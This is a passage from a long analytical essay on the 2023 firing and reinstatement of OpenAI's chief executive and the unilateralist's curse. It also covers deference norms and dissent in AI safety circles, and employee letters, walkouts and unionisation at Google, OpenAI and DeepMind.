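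OpenAI survived, and by the time of Musk's trial in 2026 it was worth $852 billion, according to KTVU's *Live updates*. But the board had new members after the reversal, and Rosie Campbell, then an OpenAI safety researcher, told the jury she had worried that they lacked the "same kind of safety experience" (The Mendocino Voice). A board's main power over a chief executive is the threat of dismissal, and after November 2023 everyone knew that a dismissal might be reversed. The directors may have left the next board with less power than if they had done nothing.

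An anonymous defence of the directors that circulated online that month argued the opposite. By this account, Altman had been about to force Toner out and take control of the board, so the directors had little to lose. They ended up with a new board that initially excluded him and had agreed to investigate him. That outcome looked better in November 2023 than in March 2024, when he rejoined the board.

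### Verdicts on the board

Commentators on the firing argued about whether the directors should have consulted more people, explained themselves and foreseen the reaction. The "unilateralist's curse" argument raises the same questions, but hardly any published verdict on the firing uses the term.

The harshest judgement came from the staff, whose letter told the directors that "you do not have the competence to oversee OpenAI", as another Fortune (2023) article reports. Microsoft's Satya Nadella told Bloomberg that "surprises are bad" and asked for changes to how OpenAI was governed. Evan Epstein, who directs a centre for business law at UC Law San Francisco, said in Fortune (2023) that people in Silicon Valley tend not to focus on governance and that "bad governance can destroy a company". The journalist Kara Swisher called the directors "a clod of a board". These critics mostly faulted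 how the directors handled Altman's removal, and they could have held the same opinion even if every accusation against him were true.

Joshua Achiam, an OpenAI researcher, gave a milder version of this judgement in 2024. He thought the directors meant well and did not deserve hatred, and that firing Altman was wrong but not obviously unreasonable. He argued that even if the firing had been right, the directors owed everyone with a stake in the company a clear and convincing explanation.

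Platformer thought the directors had "got almost everything wrong", but were right to worry about the terms on which companies build AI. It noted that Altman was seeking billions of dollars for a separate AI chip company, which fit poorly with a mission of careful development. Platformer argued that the directors had said so little that they let Altman become "the protagonist and hero of this story". Others explained the firing instead. The next day, OpenAI's chief operating officer, Brad Lightcap, told staff that it had nothing to do with malfeasance or safety and was a breakdown in communication. But Platformer also thought the board could not have won even with a good explanation, because Altman was too popular and ChatGPT's success had made the nonprofit an afterthought for employees.

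Platformer also charged that the affair had made AI safety advocates look like laughingstocks. Two of the four directors, Toner and Tasha McCauley, had worked in the effective altruism movement. In online discussions that weekend, some members of the movement called the firing a disaster for effective altruism and compared it to the collapse of Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange, FTX, a year earlier. The decision hurt them too, although nobody had consulted them and the directors weren't acting on the movement's behalf. The reputational damage does not seem to have lasted with the public, judging by the huge and largely sympathetic response to Jacob Coxon's warnings in 2026. It may have lasted longer among investors and founders deciding whether to accept a board like OpenAI's.

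Several writers defended the directors. Understanding AI's *Firing Sam Altman hasn't worked out for OpenAI's board* argued that their actions make no sense for an ordinary start-up, but that OpenAI was a nonprofit with a mission. The blogger Zvi, in *OpenAI #12*, concluded that Altman deserved to be fired, above all for lying to directors about what other directors had said, in an attempt to force one of them out. If that is what happened, the board was partly defending its ability to do its job. Zvi also thought the directors had badly mishandled the firing and its aftermath.

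In *Kara Swisher, Sam Altman, and the OpenAI Board*, the AI critic Gary Marcus rejected Swisher's verdict and argued that the directors were right to call Altman out. In *Disturbing and misleading efforts to defame Helen Toner through misdirection*, he added that they had acted in good faith, since they gave up their own seats and reinstated Altman when the company would otherwise have ended. This is a fair reply to anyone who thinks the directors wanted to destroy OpenAI, but it doesn't address the objection from Achiam, who never doubted their intentions.

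At Musk's trial, David Schizer, Musk's expert witness on nonprofits, took the strictest view of a board's duty. Musk's lawyer asked him to suppose that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review and had falsely told others that it didn't need one. Schizer answered that a board could not accept this even if the model turned out to be safe. But Murati testified that the review took place, so Schizer's opinion may apply only to the false statement.

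### The former directors and their successors

In The Economist in May 2024, Toner and McCauley defended their decision to remove Altman, according to Business Insider, and argued that governments must regulate AI companies because the companies can't be trusted to govern themselves. Hetzner (2024), in *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired*, quotes their conclusion that "self-governance cannot reliably withstand the pressure of profit incentives". They thought that if any company could have governed itself, it would have been OpenAI.

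In arguing for regulation, Toner and McCauley partly concede that the board's legal authority was not enough. The directors had the right to decide, but people with money at stake could overrule them within a week. Regulation would put the decision with a body that employees can't threaten to leave. Toner and McCauley also had an obvious reason to blame the structure for a failure that came partly from their own lack of preparation.

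Bret Taylor and Larry Summers replied on behalf of the new board in the same magazine a few days later. According to Reuters' *OpenAI responds to warnings of self governance by former board members* (2024), they rejected the claim that concerns about AI safety had made Altman's removal necessary, and cited the outside review. They wrote that they had found Altman "highly forthcoming" in six months of almost daily contact. They answered the complaint that the old board had learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter by saying that OpenAI had released it as a research project, using a model that had already been available for more than eight months.

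Much of this reply does not address Toner's accusation, which was that Altman had misled the old board. His behaviour towards a new board, after he had been fired once for lack of candour, is little evidence of how he treated the old one. The point about ChatGPT explains why the launch may have seemed too small to mention, but Taylor and Summers did not say that anyone had told the directors. Their best evidence is the review, which the two of them had overseen as directors.

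Toner's case is hard to judge because it depends on a pattern of incidents. She told the interviewer that Altman always had an innocent-sounding explanation for each one, but that after years of this all four directors had stopped believing him. *An evaluation of Helen Toner’s interview on the TED AI Show* goes through her claims one at a time, which is the right way to find out how well each is supported. But a pattern can be convincing even when no single incident would justify a dismissal. The directors had seen the incidents build up over years, while the staff had to form an opinion over a weekend.

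### Oversight at other companies

A Lawfare article describes OpenAI's nonprofit board as the guarantor of its mission. In 2023 the independent directors held no shares but still had trouble standing up to people who did. OpenAI's lawyers told the jury in 2026 that the nonprofit's stake in the business was worth about $200 billion, so its directors today would also have to consider that a dismissal like Altman's could wipe out much of the charity's wealth.

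Anthropic's closest equivalent is its Long-Term Benefit Trust. Another Lawfare article explains that the company hired lawyers and law professors to design it and that its members have no financial interest in the company. When Anthropic announced the trust in 2023, it planned for the trustees to choose a growing share of the directors and eventually most of them. The board would still decide whether to keep the chief executive, so a dismissal would need both groups to agree, or at least one group to accept the other's choice of people. That should make mistakes rarer, but it also gives opponents of a good decision more chances to stop it.

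Anthropic's plan also let a large enough majority of shareholders change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent. This is more orderly than what happened at OpenAI, where investors and staff had to improvise a way to overrule the board. But it still leaves the decision to people with an interest in the company's value, as OpenAI's staff had. Lawfare warned that, after the events at OpenAI, even a body able to override a chief executive might not be enough.

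Meta's board, at the other extreme, could not do what OpenAI's did, because Mark Zuckerberg controls most of the shareholder votes and can replace directors who oppose him. The unilateralist's curse is no reason to prefer this arrangement. Having a single decision-maker avoids the curse within the company, but nobody corrects that person's mistakes, and the company is still one of several that could each release a dangerous model.

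Google's outside advisory council on AI ethics was undone in much the same way as OpenAI's board. Google announced the council in March 2019 and cancelled it about a week later, after thousands of employees objected to one of its members. The council had no power to fire anybody. Employees can apparently undo an oversight body they dislike even when it doesn't threaten their shares, which makes it less likely that money alone explains the revolt at OpenAI.

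### Four changes to the case

People criticised OpenAI's board for different reasons, so a change that addressed one complaint would have left others unresolved. The table gives a judgement of how each group would have reacted if the directors had acted differently.

| Change | Critics of the secrecy | Critics of the missing explanation | People worried about safety advocates' reputation | Defenders of the board | The new board |
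|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publish reasons the same day | Same | Mostly satisfied | Less worried | More confident | Same |
| Warn staff a week ahead | Satisfied | Partly satisfied | Hard to say | Critical | Same |
| Commission an outside review first | Partly satisfied | Satisfied if the findings came out | Less worried | Same | Could have changed sides |
| Suspend Altman during a review | Mostly satisfied | Partly satisfied | Less worried | Mostly the same | Could have changed sides |

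Publishing their reasons would have changed the most minds for the least risk. The directors had documented examples, such as Altman's false assurance about the safety panel and GPT-4. It would also have let outsiders check the directors' judgement. But readers tend to judge a list of complaints by the weakest one, and a public accusation of lying can lead to a lawsuit. If Platformer is right that the board could not have won, an explanation would have improved the board's reputation but not saved its decision.

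Warning the staff would have answered the objection that four people decided for everyone. It would probably also have stopped Altman's removal before the board could vote, and the board's defenders would have seen that as a failure of duty. Telling only the executive team and Microsoft a day ahead might have been a better compromise. The directors would at least have learned that Murati was not ready to defend the decision.

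An outside review before the vote would have given the directors a second opinion that didn't depend on Sutskever and Murati. It is also the only change likely to have moved Taylor and Summers, who relied on a later review that found no need for removal. They would have had little left to argue if the earlier review had found that removal was needed. If it had found no such need, the directors might have chosen something milder, such as stricter reporting rules. Secrecy would again have been a problem. If each of thirty people interviewed had a one in ten chance of warning Altman, he would almost certainly have found out.

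Suspending Altman first would have avoided that difficulty, because the directors would no longer have needed to hide the review from him. Shear promised an independent investigation when he took over, but by then the directors had already announced their conclusion. A suspension would have been easier to reverse without anyone losing face, and the directors would have been asking staff to wait for a conclusion rather than accept one. The share sale would still have been a problem, because Thrive would presumably have held back its money until the review ended, giving employees a strong reason to demand a quick result in Altman's favour.

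## Can norms of deference be used to silence dissent?

Unlike OpenAI's directors, who had the power to dismiss a chief executive, most people who are told not to act alone have much less power than the people telling them. Many critics distrust deference norms for this reason. They argue that people inside organisations already face strong pressure not to dissent, and that a norm against acting alone adds to it. They also argue that because the people in charge choose whom everyone else must defer to, the norm protects those in charge whether or not they are right.

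### How much pressure there already is

More than half of the notable whistleblowers in Beri and Baker's sample, which covers other industries, suffered retaliation. People who left OpenAI before May 2024 could lose their shares for refusing to promise silence.

Employees can become afraid to dissent even when they aren't sure that anyone was punished for it. Ryan Beiermeister's former colleagues can't tell whether OpenAI dismissed her for opposing erotica in ChatGPT, but they know that she opposed it and then lost her job, as CNN (2026) reported.

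Even mild criticism can feel dangerous to an employee. In 2025 OpenAI sent subpoenas to nonprofits that had criticised it, saying it wanted to know whether Elon Musk, who was suing the company, was behind them. Joshua Achiam, who worked at OpenAI, wrote that "this doesn't seem great" and that he was saying so "at what is possibly a risk to my whole career", according to TechCrunch's *Silicon Valley spooks the AI safety advocates*.

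Some employees stay quiet even when no one has threatened them. A researcher explained on LessWrong why they would not join a call for safety staff to take a public stand. They disagreed with parts of the call, but they also expected that speaking out would either go unnoticed or annoy colleagues and reduce the researcher's influence inside the company.

The pressure not to dissent varies between companies and topics. After Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, Evan Hubinger wrote publicly that the company did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. Fortune reported that Samuel Marks, who leads a team there, wrote in a personal capacity that AI companies keep building because of commercial pressure and fear of "less responsible" competitors. But Anthropic's chief executive had said that he mostly agreed with Coxon, so neither Hubinger nor Marks was contradicting his employer by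 much. An employee who publicly accused Anthropic of breaking a specific promise would better test how much dissent the company tolerates.

### What the curse's authors concede

Bostrom and colleagues accept that such pressure can change the conclusion. They suggest that scholars in the past were usually too deferential to authority. If so, the curse may have moved the amount of lone action closer to the right level, and curing it would have made things worse. They therefore think the case for conformity is decisive only where the curse is stronger than whatever holds people back.

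"The Unilateralist's Curse" suggests that the incentives in science have shifted towards dissent. Before the Enlightenment, people who disagreed with the Church risked a great deal, whereas scientists now win prizes for being original and first. By the same reasoning, the paper's argument for deference applies almost in full to someone who founds an AI company or releases a powerful model before anyone else, because they can gain money and fame. It applies much less to an employee who discloses a safety failure and may lose a career, though employees are easier to lecture than founders.

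The authors also concede that deferring to existing institutions may mean deferring to biased ones. This supports the claim that people in power choose whom others must defer to. At a company, the nearest institution is management, which is often what the employee is worried about.

### "The Unilateralist's 'Curse' Is Mostly Good"

*The unilateralist's "curse" is mostly good* (Hornbein, 2020) argues that in most areas the benefits of acting alone far exceed the costs. Hornbein adds that people on LessWrong tend to bring up the curse when they want to stop somebody from doing something. He notes that the 2013 version of the paper on the curse conceded that the principle of conformity seemed to require Galileo to obey the Church, and that the 2016 version left this out.

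Hornbein lists forces that still discourage people from acting alone, including the habit of conforming, loyalty to friends, punishments that range from prison to the loss of funding, and the difficulty of finding a better way of doing things. He expects a general principle of conformity to slow progress further. He thinks people already understand the harm where caution matters, as with weapons technology, so anyone who wants restraint should point to a specific danger.

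His examples of beneficial lone action are weaker than his argument. He names Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who judged a missile warning to be a false alarm in 1983; Oskar Schindler, who saved Jews from the Holocaust; Harriet Tubman, who led enslaved people to freedom; and Ignaz Semmelweis, who made doctors wash their hands. But the authorities that Schindler and Tubman defied were not well-meaning people who had estimated the common good differently, so the curse model doesn't imply that either should have deferred. Semmelweis's colleagues could have tried hand-washing and stopped if it failed. The list also includes only people who turned out to be right.

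A comment below Hornbein's essay makes a similar point about Galileo and the Pentagon Papers. The curse model assumes that everyone is aiming at the common good, and the commenter argues that the Church and the officials in Washington were not. On this reading the two cases are not counterexamples to the model, but the model is also less useful among colleagues who hold share options, since they may not be aiming only at the common good.

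The best objection to Hornbein in the comments is that some future inventions could leave nobody alive to correct a mistake. By contrast, if the inventor of the machine gun had held back, someone else would have invented it slightly later, so one person's decision mostly changed the timing. Another commenter replied that every age could say this about its own inventions. Most ages would have been wrong, but a good record under weak technology is little evidence of what will happen under strong technology. The objection is a good reason for caution about releasing a dangerous model, but hardly a reason to keep quiet about a skipped safety test.

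### When fear and deference add up

Hypothetical numbers help show the effect of adding a norm of deference to existing fear. Suppose fifty people could make a disclosure that would do good, with a true value of +1. If each acted whenever their own estimate of its value was above zero, somebody would almost certainly disclose.

Now suppose they fear dismissal, and each will disclose only if their estimate is above 3. That requires an error of more than 2. Each person has a 2.3 per cent chance of an error that large, so the chance that at least one of the fifty discloses is 68 per cent.

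If the company then teaches its staff not to act alone, and this raises the threshold to 4, each person's chance of disclosing falls to 0.13 per cent and the group's to 6.5 per cent. The table also shows the chance of a harmful disclosure, one with a true value of −1, at the same thresholds.

| Estimate needed before disclosing | Why people hold out for it | Chance of a good disclosure | Chance of a harmful disclosure |
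|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing holds them back | over 99% | over 99% |
| 2.2 | Correcting for the curse | over 99% | 3% |
| 3 | Fear of dismissal | 68% | 0.2% |
| 4 | Fear and a deference norm | 6.5% | under 0.01% |

The method of Bostrom and colleagues gives the threshold of 2.2 for a group of fifty. Fear alone has already pushed people well past it. The norm then stops 62 of every 100 good disclosures but only about one in 600 harmful ones. If good and harmful disclosures were equally common, it would suppress nearly 400 good ones for each harmful one it prevented. That could be worthwhile for instructions on making a weapon, where one harmful disclosure might do hundreds of times more damage than a good one does good, but not for evidence that managers ignored a test.

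Small teams are the easiest to silence. If five people are able to disclose, the chance of a good disclosure is 11 per cent at a threshold of 3 and 0.7 per cent at a threshold of 4. They would need a threshold of only about 1.1 to correct for the unilateralist's curse, and at that level they would still make a good disclosure about 95 per cent of the time. So when a company limits a secret to a handful of staff, they have less reason to defer to one another, but any fear they feel is more likely to keep them silent.

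By the same arithmetic, the norm can also help. If fear is mild and raises the threshold only to 1, there is a 68 per cent chance that at least one of fifty people makes the harmful disclosure. A norm that raises the threshold to 2 cuts this to 6.5 per cent, while the good disclosure remains almost certain. Whether the norm helps therefore depends on how frightened people already are, which nobody has measured.

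Strictly read, the principle of conformity would not cause the overshoot, because it requires people to hold back only enough to offset the curse, and someone who already holds back more than that has nothing to correct. But people pass on simpler versions. *The unilateralist's curse: an explanation*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, lists several remedies, including to "simply defer to what the group is doing". This is good advice in the post's example, a dangerous virus whose genome nobody has published. An employee who applies the same rule to a safety complaint will keep quiet because everyone else has, and everyone else may be keeping quiet for the same reason.

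### Vetoes are cursed too

A heckler's veto is the power to stop people from speaking by making enough trouble about it. *The heckler's veto is also subject to the unilateralist's curse* (Davis, 2020) argues that a reviewer who can block a piece when the other reviewers think it is fine is acting alone, just like an author who publishes something that other people think harmful. Davis has also seen people cite the curse to justify censorship and suspected that they were really protecting some group's power. Davis allows that this might be paranoia, and the argument doesn't depend on it.

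Bostrom and colleagues had already said that the same problem arises in reverse when any one person can block an action, so Davis is mostly correcting people who quote only half of the theory. If a beneficial essay has a true value of +1 and any one of ten reviewers can stop it, there is an 82 per cent chance that at least one will wrongly do so. A majority vote would almost always let it through.

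Davis suggests that voting on a forum can check both kinds of error. If someone posts a stranger's home address, other users will vote the post down, and the author will learn not to do it again. Commenters pointed out that the address would still be public, that only experts may recognise some dangers, and that an expert who explains such a danger will look much like a heckler. Reviewers would have to vote before publication on information that nobody can take back.

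A veto has a remedy that a leak lacks, since an author rejected by one forum can usually publish on another. Employees have fewer alternatives, because if a manager blocks a report about a secret project, there may be nobody else who is allowed to read it.

### Cases from AI safety and effective altruism

There are few documented examples of people using these ideas to discourage criticism, and most rely on one side's account. Several involve infohazards, meaning information that could cause harm if it spreads.

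*My experience at and around MIRI and CFAR* is a 2021 account by a researcher who worked from 2015 to 2017 at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the safety of advanced AI. MIRI became secretive as its leaders came to expect human-level AI sooner. It told researchers not to ask one another about their projects, and to go through an executive who could connect people working on similar things. The researcher disagreed with the leaders about how soon such AI would arrive. According to the account, people told the researcher that talking openly about AI, even in the abstract, was endangering the world. They also discouraged a blog post estimating when AI would arrive, on the grounds that discussing the question might bring it sooner.

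Some readers defended this worry. One thought that talk of AI arriving soon had contributed to the research that led OpenAI to build much larger models, but judged that public discussion had done more good than harm. Another former employee, who had not much enjoyed working at MIRI, said that in the comments under the account its staff were honestly trying to get at the truth. So the worry was sincere and perhaps partly right. But nobody can learn how to build anything from a forecast date, and the forecast was what the researcher and the leaders disagreed about. A rule that treats such an opinion as dangerous will suppress dissent even if nobody intends it to.

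Beren (2023), in *Strong Infohazard Norms Lead To Predictable Failure Modes*, describes a similar pattern from personal experience in the AI safety community and attributes it to ordinary social dynamics, not bad intentions. Beren agrees that someone who discovers how to train models a hundred times faster should usually keep it secret, but argues that secrecy is overused. Strict secrecy, in this account, keeps new ideas within a small group of high-status people and makes it harder for newcomers to contribute, while the researchers who make AI more capable share their work freely.

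In the best-known case from effective altruism, the pressure was mainly about money. *Democratising Risk* (Cremer and Kemp, 2021) criticised the methods scholars use to study threats to humanity's survival. When it came out, Cremer wrote that it was the 28th version, that more than twenty people had reviewed it, and that the two had lost friends, collaborators and mentors over it. Some reviewers were helpful and fair, but others, often senior, tried to prevent publication, largely because they feared the paper would offend the field's main funders. Cremer and Kemp did not know whether that fear was justified.

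Those who disagreed with Cremer and Kemp told them that the community already welcomed criticism. The philosopher William MacAskill, a founder of effective altruism, replied that their experience pained him and offered to help fund in-depth criticism of the movement's ideas. The paper was published, and many readers praised it, some privately because they didn't dare to do so under their own names. The curse argument could make researchers more dependent on funders. The forum's explanation of the curse lists putting one person in charge of all grants as a possible remedy with significant drawbacks. A single funder isn't subject to the curse, but every researcher would then have to avoid offending that person.

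Sempere (2024), in *Unflattering aspects of Effective Altruism*, accuses the movement's leaders of a double standard. He says ordinary members who want to take risks have to beware of the unilateralist's curse and build consensus, while Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, gave $30 million to OpenAI on its own judgement. A reader replied that the curse did not apply because hardly anybody else in the movement could have made that grant.

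The reply is correct about the model, but it also shows why the objection is hard to dismiss. People with ordinary resources usually have many peers who could do the same thing, so the curse gives them a reason to be careful. A billionaire or a government may have no such peers, in which case the curse gives them no reason to hold back, however many people their decision affects. A community that relies on the curse alone will therefore restrain its weakest members most. To restrain the powerful, it needs a different principle, such as a duty to consult the people who will bear the consequences.

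Appeals to loyalty, like appeals to the unilateralist's curse, can be used to silence dissent. In one online dispute, a critic accused people close to Open Philanthropy of encouraging colleagues to play down their fears about AI. A prominent blogger answered that such attacks undermined allies who were trying different strategies. Another participant, who knew the funder's staff well, said they had never felt pressure from them to play down concerns.

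It is hard to say how common this is. One effective altruist's impression is that members of the movement defer to their leaders less than environmentalists or academics do. Critics reply that there are few examples of suppressed criticism because suppression works. That may be true, but nobody can test it if a lack of examples is treated as evidence for it. The cases show that secrecy norms and fear of losing funding discouraged particular pieces of writing, but none documents a leader citing the unilateralist's curse to hide something they knew to be wrong.

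### Deferring in action and in speech

Defenders of deference answer that it restricts only what people do, so they remain free to disagree. Without a rule like this, the least cautious person decides for everyone, and that person may act in the company's interest as easily as against it.

Open disagreement also makes the group worth deferring to. If nine colleagues each have an independent 75 per cent chance of being right about a yes-or-no question, a majority of them will be right 95 per cent of the time. If eight of them adopt the opinion of the most senior person, the majority will be right only 75 per cent of the time, though the group will look unanimous. A commenter on Hornbein's essay, who advised readers to "Think unilaterally, act multilaterally," described a population in which 90 per cent take their opinions from the same guru. Anyone who agrees with the guru appears to have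 the majority's support, and anyone who disagrees appears to be acting alone.

Hubinger and Marks came close to following it. They told the public that their employer was building something that could kill everyone, and they kept working there. This gave outsiders information without forcing a decision on anyone, though critics may find it absurd.

The distinction between speech and action fails when speech is itself the harmful act, as it can be when someone leaks a document or prints the design of the hydrogen bomb. MIRI keeps research secret for the same reason, since revealing a method can do harm that nobody can undo. A workable norm therefore bars people from publishing dangerous details on their own, such as the inputs that make a model misbehave, but leaves them free to say that the model is unsafe and that their managers disagree.

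Some existing norms restrict risky conduct while leaving people free to disagree. After two studies that some people thought could help makers of biological weapons, a group of scientific journals agreed to screen papers for information especially easy to misuse and to seek outside advice before publishing it. Authors could still argue in print that the screening was foolish. When microbiologists paused recombinant DNA research in 1974, they likewise restricted experiments but not opinions.

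OpenAI's exit agreements forbade criticism, even though it endangered nobody, and required people to keep the agreements themselves secret. A former MIRI researcher argues that people who can't discuss the limits on their speech don't have freedom of speech. A rule that nobody may mention also can't be corrected, because the people it wrongly silences have no way to say so. Vague rules have a similar effect, as the October 2026 dismissals at OpenAI showed.

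A fair norm of deference also binds those who invoke it, so managers who cite the unilateralist's curse to stop a disclosure should be ready to delay a model when most informed outsiders oppose its release. The person whose conduct is in question should not decide whether a concern goes further, because someone with an interest in the answer may block a good report even if they judge its value accurately.

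Even a norm that meets all these conditions has a drawback. The two OpenAI employees who emailed executives about poor monitoring before the Hugging Face break-in deferred in this way, and the executives kept to their schedule. The freedom to object does little good if nobody has to respond, so an organisation that asks its staff to defer should also require someone to answer their objections with reasons.

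## Do employees do better by acting together?

OpenAI's executives kept to their testing schedule after two employees warned them about poor monitoring. Two hundred employees would have been harder to dismiss. Collective action also weakens the unilateralist's curse, because many people have to agree before anything happens. Suppose fifty employees could sign a harmful letter with a true value of −1. If any one of them could publish it alone, somebody almost certainly would. If half of them had to sign first, and each judged independently, the chance of publication would be less than one in a million.

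### What a signature count proves

Joint letters rarely need half the staff, though, and a long list of names can mislead. In a company of 10,000 people, about 1,600 would wrongly approve of that same harmful letter, so it could collect more than a thousand sincere signatures. If the letter would do good, with a true value of +1, about 8,400 would approve. Someone who sees 1,000 names can't tell whether most of the people who approved have signed, or whether another 7,400 approved but were too busy or too frightened to sign. Organisers seldom learn why the others didn't sign.

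Signatories also tend to have read the same internal documents, so they tend to make the same mistakes, and later signatories can see who signed first. Suppose each person's impression of a letter is right 75 per cent of the time, and two respected colleagues have already signed. A third person with an unfavourable impression should still conclude that the letter is probably good, because two favourable impressions outweigh one. So should everyone after that. A list of a thousand names could then reflect the judgement of two people, and if the letter is bad, the chance that both would misjudge it was one in sixteen.

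The share of staff who join has varied widely. The Google percentages below are rough and give signatories as a share of all employees, most of whom do not work on AI.

| Joint action | People | Share of staff | Did they get what they asked for? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Petition against Project Maven, Google, 2018 | About 4,000 | 5% | Yes, but Google later dropped part of it |
| Walkout, Google, 2018 | About 20,000 | 20% | Partly |
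| Letter to OpenAI's board, 2023 | More than 700 | Over 90% | Yes, Altman returned |
| "We Will Not Be Divided", February 2026 | 573 at Google, 93 at OpenAI | 0.3% of Google | No |
| Letter against classified military work, Google, April 2026 | More than 600 | 0.3% | No |
| "Pacing the Frontier", July 2026 | 1,095 at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google | 4% | Not so far |

### Google in 2018

Thousands of Google employees signed a petition against the company's part in Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used machine learning to analyse drone footage, and several resigned. Google let the contract expire and published a set of AI principles, according to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter urging limits*. The principles included a promise not to build AI for weapons or for surveillance that violated international norms. Google quietly removed that promise from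 its website in February 2025, less than seven years after making it, according to Nolan (2026) in *UK-based Google DeepMind workers vote to unionize over military AI contracts*.

A researcher at Google DeepMind told Nolan that employees' leverage had never been very direct. It came from making a controversial project so much trouble that the company no longer thought it worthwhile. That was fairly easy with Maven, because the contract was small, reportedly about $9 million at first, and Google needed engineers that its rivals would gladly have hired.

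About one in twenty employees signed, far short of a majority. Suppose the contract would have done good, perhaps by helping analysts avoid killing civilians, with a true value of +1. Under the model, about 13,000 of Google's roughly 85,000 employees would still have wrongly opposed it, more than three times the number who signed. An organised minority that can block a project is therefore subject to the curse, much like a single person with a veto, though more people have to make the mistake.

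On 1 November 2018 about 20,000 Google workers, by the organisers' count, walked out over the company's handling of sexual harassment. The New York Times had reported that Google paid a senior executive $90 million when he left, although Google had found an accusation against him credible. A week after the walkout, Google stopped forcing employees to take harassment claims to private arbitration, and the next year it did the same for other disputes. Google did not meet the organisers' demand for an employee representative on its board. Two organisers said Google retaliated against them, which it denied, and both left in 2019.

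The walkout is easier to defend than the Maven petition on the question of who should get a vote, because the protesters were affected by the policy they opposed, whereas the people most affected by Maven lived where the drones flew.

### The military letters of 2026

In February 2026 the Pentagon was pressing Anthropic to let it use Claude for domestic mass surveillance and for weapons that kill without human oversight. Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in ‘solidarity’ with Anthropic* reports that employees of the two companies published an open letter, "We Will Not Be Divided", urging their own leaders to refuse the same demands. Lee (2026) counted 223 signatures on a Friday, and *Open Letter from Google and OpenAI Employees Raises Concerns* (2026) reported 666 the next day. The organisers checked that signatories worked where they claimed to and let them withhold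 their names from the public.

The Pentagon needed only one willing company, so the companies were in a unilateralist situation, in which whichever of them thought best of the deal, or most wanted the money, could decide for all of them. The signatories wrote that the government was trying to make each company fear that the other would give in, and that this "only works if none of us know where the others stand".

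Their letter showed employees where other employees stood, but executives made the decision. Within hours of Anthropic's talks collapsing, OpenAI had its own deal with the Pentagon, seemingly on terms Anthropic had rejected, according to Fortune (2026). Staff from rival companies, acting in a personal capacity, then filed a joint court brief supporting Anthropic.

In April, more than 560 Google employees tried again, asking the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to refuse all classified military work. The signatories included over 20 directors, vice presidents and senior researchers from DeepMind. They argued that harmful uses on classified networks could happen without employees knowing, according to ICTbusiness' *Google Employees Sign Letter Against Military AI Use*. The number of signatories grew to more than 600. Later that month, Google agreed to let the Pentagon use its Gemini models on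 classified networks for "any lawful purpose".

Several things had changed since 2018. Current and former employees told Fortune that layoffs, cost-cutting and spending on AI had weakened their bargaining power. The signatories were also a much smaller share of the company than Maven's opponents had been. OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon and others had signed similar deals, so by refusing, Google would have lost business without keeping AI out of the Pentagon.

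### A union at Google DeepMind

In May 2026 DeepMind staff in Britain tried to turn these protests into a permanent organisation. They asked Google to recognise two unions, the Communication Workers Union (CWU) and Unite, which would be the first at a frontier AI company. They wanted Google to stop the American and Israeli militaries using its AI, restore its promise about weapons, set up an independent ethics body, and give each employee the right to refuse projects on moral grounds.

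The CWU said that 98 per cent of its members at DeepMind had backed the bid. Self-selection badly biases that figure, because people who have joined a union are likely to want it recognised, and nobody had yet asked the rest of the staff.

Google declined to recognise the unions voluntarily but offered talks through ACAS, a public mediation body (Morningstar, *Google rejects DeepMind UK staff move to unionise, offers talks*). The talks failed. In November, after a change in the law, the company let another union, Prospect, recruit in its British offices (Stan, 2026, *Google opens its UK offices to union recruiters*). On 12 November the CWU and Unite asked the Central Arbitration Committee, the government body that settles such disputes, to confirm that they had enough support to trigger a ballot (Bot Mutiny, 2026, *Google DeepMind Staff Seek UK Union Ballot*). A CWU official said that managers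 had treated the talks as "an administrative box-ticking exercise". Google says it has acted in good faith throughout.

*DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* (Steinhorn, 2026) reports that by 1 December organisers expected a vote soon among about 1,200 London staff, and would need a simple majority of those voting to win. Steinhorn is openly sympathetic to the campaign and writes for a newsletter published by The Worker Agency, a labour advocacy firm.

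A ballot avoids most of the weaknesses of an open letter. Everyone in the group gets a vote, the organisers count the votes against, and nobody sees how a colleague voted. But the staff would be voting on whether to unionise, not on whether the Pentagon should have Gemini. If only half of them voted, just over 300 people could decide the result.

A win might not give them a say over military work either. According to Steinhorn, DeepMind holds that the union could negotiate holiday pay and hours but not which contracts and technologies people work on. The company has a good legal case, because a union that wins recognition through the committee can normally insist on bargaining over pay, hours and holidays but nothing else. The organisers have a better chance with informal pressure. Sofia Liguori, a researcher who supports the union and resigned over DeepMind's military contracts, argues that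 the company could not risk a strike by the people who maintain Gemini. But British law protects strikers only when the dispute is mainly about employment matters.

### Where American labour law stops

Most employees of frontier AI companies work in the United States, where few technology workers belong to a union. Steinhorn puts union membership at 3.7 per cent in computing and mathematical jobs, compared with 10 per cent in other jobs. Even without a union, the National Labor Relations Act of 1935 lets most private-sector employees act together for their "mutual aid or protection", and an employer may not fire them for it. The act excludes supervisors and contractors, so a team leader who signs a letter may have less protection than the people on the team.

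The act is hard for safety staff to rely on because it protects people looking after their own interests as employees. In 1953 the Supreme Court upheld the firing of television technicians who, during a dispute over their union contract, had handed out leaflets attacking the quality of their station's programmes. The leaflets never mentioned the dispute, so the court treated them as disloyalty to the employer. In 2004 the National Labor Relations Board, which enforces the act, ruled against nurses who had phoned a state hotline about dangerous heat in a nursing home. It found that they were worried about the patients, not their own working conditions.

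AI researchers who jointly warn that a model could help someone make a biological weapon are in much the same position as those nurses. They would be better protected if they complained that managers punish people who raise concerns, or that testers have to work all weekend to meet a launch date. Employees therefore have a reason to describe a public danger as a workplace grievance, which may help them keep their jobs but make the warning harder to understand.

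Employees are also easier to recruit for complaints about the workplace. In July 2026 more than 4,500 Google employees signed a petition for job security, according to the Taiwanese site TechNews' *Google 員工總部集會抗議，4,500 人連署要皮查伊給就業保障* (2026). That was over seven times as many as had signed against classified work that spring.

Employees who do more than sign a letter or petition take a larger risk. In April 2024 Google fired about fifty workers, by the organisers' count, after sit-ins against Project Nimbus, a cloud-computing contract with the Israeli government. Google said they had disrupted its offices, and the law seldom protects people who occupy their employer's property, whatever they are protesting about.

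### Colleagues who can't compare notes

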